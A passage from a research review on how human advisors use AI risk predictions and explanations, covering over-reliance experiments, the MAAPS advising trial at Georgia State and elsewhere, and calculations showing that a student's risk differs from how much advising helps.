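Participants often switched to the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Among those with no experience of AI, participants who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience were better at telling the two apart with text, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong. But with bar charts, they followed wrong suggestions (59%) more often than right ones (53%). Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance, and some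 could be due to chance.

Another weakness in the comparison between formats is that they were tested in two different rounds. Participants who saw highlights or no explanation were in the first round, in which the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and worked backwards to produce the explanations. Those who saw text or bar charts were in the second, which used a real but deliberately weakened model. Some of the apparent effect of the text and charts could therefore come from the change of model.

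The clearest finding is that participants often paid little attention to the AI's advice. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and any explanation. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. However, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and across the study participants spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that didn't.

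It's reasonable to skip an explanation for something you already believe, but this makes explanations unlikely to correct errors that a person and a model share. In the earlier example, the advisor and the model were both wrong about 10 students, and an advisor who behaves like these participants would hardly look at the explanations for those students' predictions.

### Trust, understanding and fairness

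Some older experiments distinguished trust from good judgement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how well MBA students would do, and let them bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model make errors were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

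People aren't always averse to algorithms, though. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed 199 online participants a graduate admissions algorithm, using invented applicants. Some participants could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, and some could see how the weighted features added up. Both designs improved scores on a quiz about the algorithm, and the interactive one helped more but took longer. Neither the design nor how well participants understood the algorithm affected their trust in it. An advisor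 could learn a great deal from a what-if simulation without trusting the model any more, which is good if the model is poor.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether a transparent model helps people catch errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model and its workings were better at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely when that would have helped. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra information distracted them. Advisors may therefore not catch errors just because a model is interpretable, though analysts still might, as Rudin argued.

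Later experiments with students and tutors have mostly found the same. Explanations often change how many of a model's predictions people accept, but do less to help them choose which ones to accept.

Students' views of a model's fairness are also a poor guide to its quality. Lünich and Keller (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, showed each of 1,047 German students one of four decision trees that predicted dropout. The tree was either simple, with two levels, or complex, with up to five, and a note gave its accuracy as 65% or 95%.

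Students rated the simple tree slightly fairer, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (standardised effects of 0.13 for how well the tree explained its prediction and 0.10 for the fairness of the outcome). They noticed the stated accuracy, but it made no detectable difference to either rating. Both ratings were much more strongly related to how well students felt they understood the tree (0.69 and 0.43). These are correlations, though, and people who like a system may also be more inclined to say they understand it.

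Nobody's degree depended on these decision trees, and a student wrongly flagged by a model that was 65% accurate might care more about its accuracy. Still, a university that judged its model by students' approval could keep one that was easy to understand but inaccurate.

*Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025) adds little on advising. The study consisted of interviews with seven people from the author's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends, who tried out a simulated loan-approval system. They preferred explanations that were consistent and gave context, and one wanted to ask the system questions. The study reports no effect sizes and no measure of whether people noticed wrong decisions.

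### Would advisors do better?

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used members of the public or paid online workers. Advisors differ from these participants in experience, knowledge of the student and available time.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the closest comparison of experienced and inexperienced people in education. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of just writing "good job". An AI's verdicts were right 80% of the time. The table shows how often people made mistakes without the AI and with its verdict but no explanation.

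| | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes where the AI was wrong: without it, with it | 52%, 66% | 54%, 76% |
| Mistakes where the AI was right: without it, with it | 25%, 21% | 22%, 13% |
| Overall accuracy with the AI's verdict | 70% | 74% |

The tutors were misled less by the AI's wrong verdicts than the online participants were, but they also benefited less from its correct ones and ended up slightly less accurate. Adding written reasons made both groups more likely to accept the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, and did not significantly improve accuracy.

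Experienced advisors' distrust of LADA fits this pattern, but Chen's tutors are an imperfect stand-in for such advisors. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without the AI they were no better at the task than the online participants. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when someone with years of relevant experience disagrees with a model. Experience might make people right more often when they overrule a model, or it might only make them less willing to change their minds.

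Advisors also know things that aren't in the data. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, simulated this by asking online participants to predict whether school students would pass, and giving them three facts about each student that the model lacked, including weekly study hours. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, participants working without it were right 62% of the time. Those who saw its prediction but weren't told its confidence was low were right only 36–38% of the time, so the extra facts did not protect them from the model's errors.

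An advisor can learn much more from talking with a student than from three extra columns in a table, but this doesn't help if the score is used only to decide whom to contact. The advisor never meets the students left off the list, so they can't correct the model's mistakes about those students.

These experiments are good evidence that people have trouble telling correct predictions from incorrect ones when they have only a short record. An advisor working quickly through a list is in a similar position. In a meeting, however, an advisor can ask questions that the participants couldn't, so the percentages probably don't apply there.

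### Remedies for over-reliance

The simplest remedy is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. This is one of a group of techniques, called cognitive forcing, that make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in 2021 and found that they reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

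Making a judgement before seeing a suggestion doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. Spillner's participants judged first and still followed a third of the wrong suggestions that contradicted them. The longer they had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it, so judging first might also make people stick to their own mistakes.

In one experiment, having more time helped people reject a model's wrong predictions. Rastogi and colleagues first tested 47 people, telling them that the model was 85% accurate, although the predictions they saw were right only 58% of the time. The researchers had deliberately reversed some correct predictions. Participants accepted 52% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25.

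A larger experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. Giving participants 25 seconds when the model had low confidence and 10 seconds otherwise did not by itself help them correct wrong predictions. Another group had the same time limits and also saw whether the model's confidence was low or high. When the model was wrong and unsure, this group was right in 44% of cases, compared with 36–38% in the other groups that saw its predictions. That was an improvement, but well below the 62% that people achieved without the model. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, at 61–62%.

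The evidence on displaying uncertainty is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance, along with explanations that show which features mattered. They list cognitive forcing and second opinions as helpful, but each entry in their list rests on only a few studies. Rastogi's experiment combined the confidence label with extra time, so it can't show which helped.

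An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes a prediction easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An advisor can check "three missed assignments" in seconds by opening the course platform, but has nothing to look up when a SHAP bar attributes 12 percentage points to "engagement".

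*AI Watchdog* also describes how three cognitive forcing techniques failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This task resembles advising more than most do, since it involved predicting what a person would do. The techniques worked least well for participants who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

Judging a case before seeing the prediction adds little work to a meeting that would happen anyway. The advisor can read the transcript, write down a plan and then open the prediction, much as the European advisors did with LADA. This is far less practical when advisors are deciding whom to contact. An advisor with 600 students who read every file before looking at the risk scores would lose the time the scores were supposed to save.

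## Do students benefit, and does the advisor or the model make the difference?

The best evidence comes from MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success), a large randomised trial that began at 11 American public universities in autumn 2016. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation, evaluated it independently and published the four-year results in *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (2021) and the six-year results in a final report with the same title (2023).

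### Seven more graduates in every hundred

The students in the trial came from low-income families, were the first in their family to attend college, or both. Ithaka S+R randomly assigned some of them a MAAPS advisor. This advisor regularly reviewed the student's course plan for the whole degree, watched for alerts from an early-warning system and contacted the student when either suggested a problem. The other students got their university's usual advising.

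Georgia State University led the project. Five specially trained advisors worked on it there over the years, three at a time, each with about 150 students instead of the university's usual 300 or so. Their early-warning system was part of EAB's Navigate, and students couldn't see its ratings. Over four years, the advisors logged an average of 22 interactions with each student.

The university's data include 1,037 participants, of whom 520 had a MAAPS advisor. Ithaka S+R analysed 964 after removing students who turned out to be ineligible, opted out or died.

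| Georgia State | Usual advising | MAAPS advising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average after four years | 2.94 | 3.10 | 0.16 |
| Credits after four years | 85.5 | 91.1 | 5.6 |
| Graduated within four years | 29% | 33% | 4 points (not significant) |
| Graduated within six years | 61% | 68% | 7 points |

A gain of seven percentage points means one additional graduate for every 14 students who had a MAAPS advisor. The standard error is about 3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 1 to 13 points.

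Some students gained much more than others. Grades improved mostly in the lower half of the grade distribution. Among Black students, the graduation rate was 70% with MAAPS advising and 55% without it, while among all other students it was 69% and 68%. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students may have benefited more partly because they received more help. Advisors logged an average of 47 actions for each of them over four years, compared with 42. That difference looks too small to explain why their graduation rate rose by 15 percentage points and that of other students by 1, unless the additional help came at crucial moments. Black students also had more room for improvement, since a smaller share of them graduated under the usual advising.

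### Ten universities without a gain

Across all 11 universities and 10,037 students, 70% of each group graduated within six years. Georgia State was the only university with a significant gain. At the University of California, Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled after six years was 5 percentage points lower with MAAPS advising. The p-value was 0.06, below the 0.10 threshold Ithaka S+R used for significance, so this is weak evidence of harm.

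With 11 universities, one of them might look successful by luck. Georgia State's graduation result had a p-value of 0.018. If MAAPS had no effect anywhere, the chance that at least one of 11 universities would produce a result that extreme is

$$1-(1-0.018)^{11} = 18\%$$

The grade result is less likely to be luck, because its p-value was 0.001 and the same calculation gives about 1%. Georgia State was also an obvious candidate for success before the trial began, because it had advised students this way for years. It was the only university to continue the programme after the third year.

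The other universities had trouble delivering the programme. Nine gave students a MAAPS advisor in addition to their usual one, and many students preferred the advisor they already knew. A few universities had no working early-alert system for the first half of the programme. Six lost advisors or other staff within two years, which pushed some caseloads well above 150. Oregon State and Purdue showed gains after two and a half years, but these had faded by the end of the fourth year, after the programme had stopped there.

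These reasons are plausible, but Ithaka S+R identified them by comparing universities that differed in many ways. The trial didn't randomly assign universities to have one or two advisors per student, so it can't show which problem mattered most.

### Why the risk score can't take the credit

MAAPS students at Georgia State got regular reviews of their degree plans, outreach prompted by alerts, and an advisor with special training and half the usual caseload. The trial tested these together, so the seven-point difference could have come from any one of them or from a combination.

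The comparison is especially uninformative about the risk score because the control group also received data-based advising and proactive outreach, only less intensively. The trial would not have detected a benefit from alerts that helped both groups equally, and the smaller caseloads could have produced the whole gain even if the alerts were useless.

The technology may have helped. Georgia State's MAAPS advisors did not contact their students more often than MAAPS advisors elsewhere, and Ithaka S+R singled out the quality of the university's alert tools and student support. Better alerts may have helped advisors choose the right moment to call. But Georgia State also had a central advising office and long experience of proactive advising, so the comparison with other universities can't separate the effect of the software from that of the organisation.

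### Information the software didn't have

*Discretion in the Loop* examines what the advisors contributed to the Georgia State programme. They logged 5,269 meetings over four years, ticking what they had done on a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counselling. They also wrote 1,888 comments.

The comments contain many details that would be hard to find in a student database. One advisor chose classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Another let a struggling student drop mathematics and take it in the summer, because the student had already managed summer classes. A third student wanted to postpone mathematics only for a "break" and needed more credits that autumn, so the advisor strongly encouraged the student to take the course. A model with only administrative records might have treated the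 last two requests alike.

The researchers call an advisor's action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions: it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of relevant information the algorithm lacks, and that information is part of why it works. Putting a student's classes close together would qualify if it helped the student attend and the advisor did it because of the student's health condition. Recommending an easy course to everyone wouldn't qualify, even if every student who took it got an A.

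To look for such actions in the logs, the researchers adapted an existing statistical test. It asks whether an advisor's action $A$ is related to the student's outcome $Y$ among students with the same administrative features $X$. The null hypothesis is that it isn't:

$$H_0: A \perp Y \mid X$$

The test works as follows:

1. The software pairs students whose administrative records are nearly identical.
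2. For each pair, it tosses a virtual coin and, on heads, swaps the two students' actions but leaves their outcomes alone.
3. It counts how often action and outcome differ in the shuffled data, with each coded as 1 or 0.
4. It repeats the shuffling many times and checks whether the real data have unusually few differences.

Suppose Ana and Ben started university with the same record. Ana's advisor helped her build a degree plan, and she got a high grade average. Ben's advisor didn't, and his grades were lower. In the real data, the student who got help has the higher grades, and swapping the advisors' actions would reverse that. One pair is too little evidence, but if help lines up with high grades better in only 20 of 1,000 shuffled datasets than in the real one, the p-value is 21/1,001, or about 0.02.

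An advisor may also choose an action because a student is in trouble, so the researchers repeated every test in the opposite direction to detect actions associated with worse outcomes.

Five types of intervention were still significantly associated with student outcomes after correction for multiple testing. Students who got help with a degree plan were more likely to have a grade average of at least 3.5 that term. Students whom advisors asked to make an appointment, told to correct their schedule or warned about their progress were less likely to reach that average. Students for whom advisors recommended a schedule were more likely to stay enrolled the next term. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data, hence the estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly targeted using information outside the algorithm.

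### Why passing the test doesn't prove expertise

If advisors target their actions expertly, those actions should be linked to outcomes, unless their effects cancel exactly, which is unlikely. Other things can produce the same link, so finding it is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise. The researchers prove that no analysis of the features, actions and outcomes alone can determine whether advisors have expertise, because the data can be identical with or without it.

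One alternative is that the action helps all students equally. If degree plans raise everyone's grades and advisors hand them out at random, students with plans will do better even though the advisors showed no skill in choosing whom to help. Another is that the student's intentions explain both the action and the outcome. A student who asks what to take next term probably already plans to return, so the recommended schedule may have made no difference. The comments include several such requests.

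The three actions linked with lower grades may have harmed students, or advisors may have picked students who were already struggling. The comments support the second explanation. But being able to recognise that a student is struggling doesn't mean an advisor can help.

The estimate of two in three also counts every use of an intervention that passed the test. If advisors tailored only a tenth of their schedule recommendations and the test detected a link, all the recommendations would count, so the estimate could be too high. It could also be too low, because the test may have had too little data to detect expertise in some rarer interventions.

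A more serious limitation is that the researchers matched students mostly on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades and test scores, and left out later college grades. They also had no access to the risk scores. An advisor who warned a student after two failed courses could therefore appear to be using information unavailable to an algorithm, even though any early-warning system with up-to-date grades would have it. The results are better evidence that advisors outperform a model fixed at enrolment than that they add much to one updated with college grades.

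Software could also record some of the information in the comments. Of the 166 reasons the researchers identified for asking students to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, most often a missed or unbooked appointment. A scheduling program could flag missed and unbooked appointments automatically. Reasons that come up only once or twice would be harder to flag, such as the health condition or a student who was at college mainly because of pressure from a parent.

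The study is therefore good evidence that advisors used information from conversations, and weaker evidence that this information improved students' results. It doesn't show how much of the seven-point gain came from the advisors' judgement, because the researchers didn't compare advisors who could use their discretion with others who had to follow a fixed procedure.

### Adding predictions to ordinary advising

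*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021), by Plak and colleagues, comes closer to testing the predictions themselves. It reports a randomised trial at a large Dutch university in which student counsellors received information about each first-year student's risk. The system accurately predicted which students were at risk, but counselling that used it did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance. Plak and colleagues suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommendations for how to help students.

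Together with the Georgia State result, this suggests that more intensive advising matters more than a risk score. The Dutch university added predictions and saw no gain, while Georgia State, which already used data, added advising time and planning, and its students did better. But the other ten MAAPS universities also paid for additional advisors and saw no gain after six years, so adding advisors isn't enough by itself either. A trial that finds no significant effect can still miss a small one.

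Tinne De Laet and colleagues studied an advising dashboard in everyday use at a university in Ecuador. The dashboard changed students' study plans but showed no short-term effect on achievement. A changed plan might still help students later, for example by preventing them from taking a course too early, but it might also be no better than the original.

A new dashboard apparently didn't change advising at the American university that Kyte and colleagues studied. Advisors reported no significant change in how often they reached out to students first or discussed students' wider needs. This was also true of the 33 who used the dashboard. The team didn't measure student outcomes, but the dashboard is unlikely to have improved them much if it didn't change the advising.

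Opacity can't be the main reason, because this dashboard counted risk factors that an advisor could read. The more common complaint was that it repeated information available elsewhere. Of the 27 advisors interviewed, five used the dashboard, 13 knew about it but didn't use it, and nine didn't know about it. When they described the difficulties of their job, they mentioned university policies 65 times and caseloads 42 times, but never a lack of data. One advisor objected that the dashboard treated changing majors as a risk factor, even though exploring different subjects is part of college.

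More personal contact doesn't necessarily help flagged students either. Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit* describes randomised trials at two English universities, Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam, with students whose engagement had dropped. Some received only an email and others also received a phone call, but the two groups' engagement afterwards was almost identical. Since every student got an email, the comparison doesn't show whether contacting them was useful, and the phone call could have helped in ways that the engagement data missed.

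*Discretion in the Loop* cites a study that found similarly small effects from an early-warning system in Wisconsin's public schools. The study compared pupils just above and just below a cutoff in the risk score. These pupils were nearly alike except for the label, so differences in their later results can be attributed to it. The researchers had no data on what the schools did for flagged pupils. School pupils also have daily contact with teachers, so the result may not carry over to universities.

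### What a better model adds to 100 meetings

An office with limited time can work out roughly what it would gain from a more accurate model. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students will leave without help, and that advisors have time to meet 100. The expected number of departures they prevent is

$$\text{meetings} \times \text{share who would leave} \times \text{share of those leavers whom a meeting keeps}$$

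In this hypothetical case, 50 of the 100 students ranked highest by a simple model would leave, compared with 60 of the 100 ranked highest by a more accurate black box. The table shows how many departures the meetings would prevent.

| How the office picks 100 students | Leavers reached | If a meeting keeps 2% of them | If it keeps 10% | If it keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
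| Simple model | 50 | 1.0 | 5 | 10 |
| Black-box model | 60 | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |

If meetings retain 10% of the students met who would otherwise leave, choosing whom to meet with the simple model instead of at random prevents three more departures. Using the black box instead of the simple model prevents one more. Improving the meetings slightly, so that they retain 12%, would also prevent one more departure. If the meetings have no effect, neither model prevents any departures.

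A 10% effect from one meeting is probably optimistic. At Georgia State, the share of students who didn't graduate fell from 39% to 32%, a reduction of about 18%, but this took years of contact with a dedicated advisor. If the effect were 2%, an office with 100 meetings a year would need to use the better model for about five years to keep one more student.

The assumed gap between the models may also be too large. AdVizor's random forest had a larger lead, but the logistic regression it was compared with performed poorly. The well-built models in Virginia were much closer together in overall accuracy.

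Extra accuracy matters more when the same model guides many meetings. A state system with 5,000 places could keep 50 more students a year at the 10% effect, which might easily justify a better algorithm. Accuracy matters less when advisors have time for nearly everyone. With 1,000 places in the example, all three methods would reach all 200 leavers, and the ranking would affect only who comes first. This is another reason not to credit Georgia State's gain to its risk score. Its MAAPS advisors were responsible for everyone in their group, so the score could affect the timing and amount of help but not who had an advisor.

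### Risk is not the same as responsiveness

The calculation assumes that a meeting is equally likely to keep any student who would otherwise leave. In reality, some students leave for reasons that an advisor can do little about. The quantity that matters for choosing whom to meet is

$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{leaves without a meeting}) - P(\text{leaves after a meeting})$$

A risk score estimates only something like the first term. Three invented groups show how much this can matter:

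| Student's situation | Leaves without a meeting | Leaves after a meeting | Departures prevented per 100 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't pay next term's fees | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Failed one course and has planned too heavy a term | 45% | 33% | 12 |
| Doing well | 5% | 5% | 0 |

If enough of these students can't pay, a model that ranks them all correctly by risk would give that group all 100 places. The meetings would reach 80 students who would otherwise leave, and keep two of them enrolled. A less accurate model that couldn't distinguish the first two groups might give each 50 places, which would reach only about 62 leavers but keep seven. The more accurate model would keep fewer students because it is better at finding those whom a meeting rarely helps.

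High-risk students can be the ones who benefit most. At Georgia State, the grade gains were concentrated in the lower half of the grade distribution, which is a reason not to leave weaker students out on the assumption that they can't be helped. But this result doesn't show whether the tenth of students at highest risk gained more or less than those just above them.

How well students respond also depends on the kind of help. Georgia State has a separate programme that gives students up to $2,500 to clear an unpaid balance so they can stay enrolled. Ithaka S+R's evaluation concluded that the grants shortened the time students took to finish their degrees. A student who can't pay might respond very well to a grant and hardly at all to a conversation about courses. A university may also choose to help the students at greatest risk because it thinks they have the strongest claim, even if the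 same meeting would help someone else more.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because the university never sees the same student both with and without an advising meeting. It has to compare similar students who did and didn't get one, preferably assigned at random. A more complex algorithm trained on ordinary records doesn't solve this problem, and neither does a SHAP chart, which explains the prediction rather than the effect of a meeting. *Discretion in the Loop* cites work by Liu, Barocas and colleagues showing that accurate predictions of students' outcomes aren't enough to choose effective interventions.

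Past help can distort a model's estimates of who needs help. Suppose advisors have met every student in the second group for years, and 33% of these students have left. A model trained on their records will predict a 33% risk. If the office then offers meetings only to students with a predicted risk above 40%, it will stop meeting this group, and the share who leave will rise to 45%. The prediction was accurate for students who met an advisor, but the office used it to decide who needed a meeting.

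An advisor can sometimes correct for this by asking the student what the problem is. If a student with a high risk score turns out to have an unpaid bill, the advisor can send the student to the grants office and give the next appointment to someone who needs help choosing courses.
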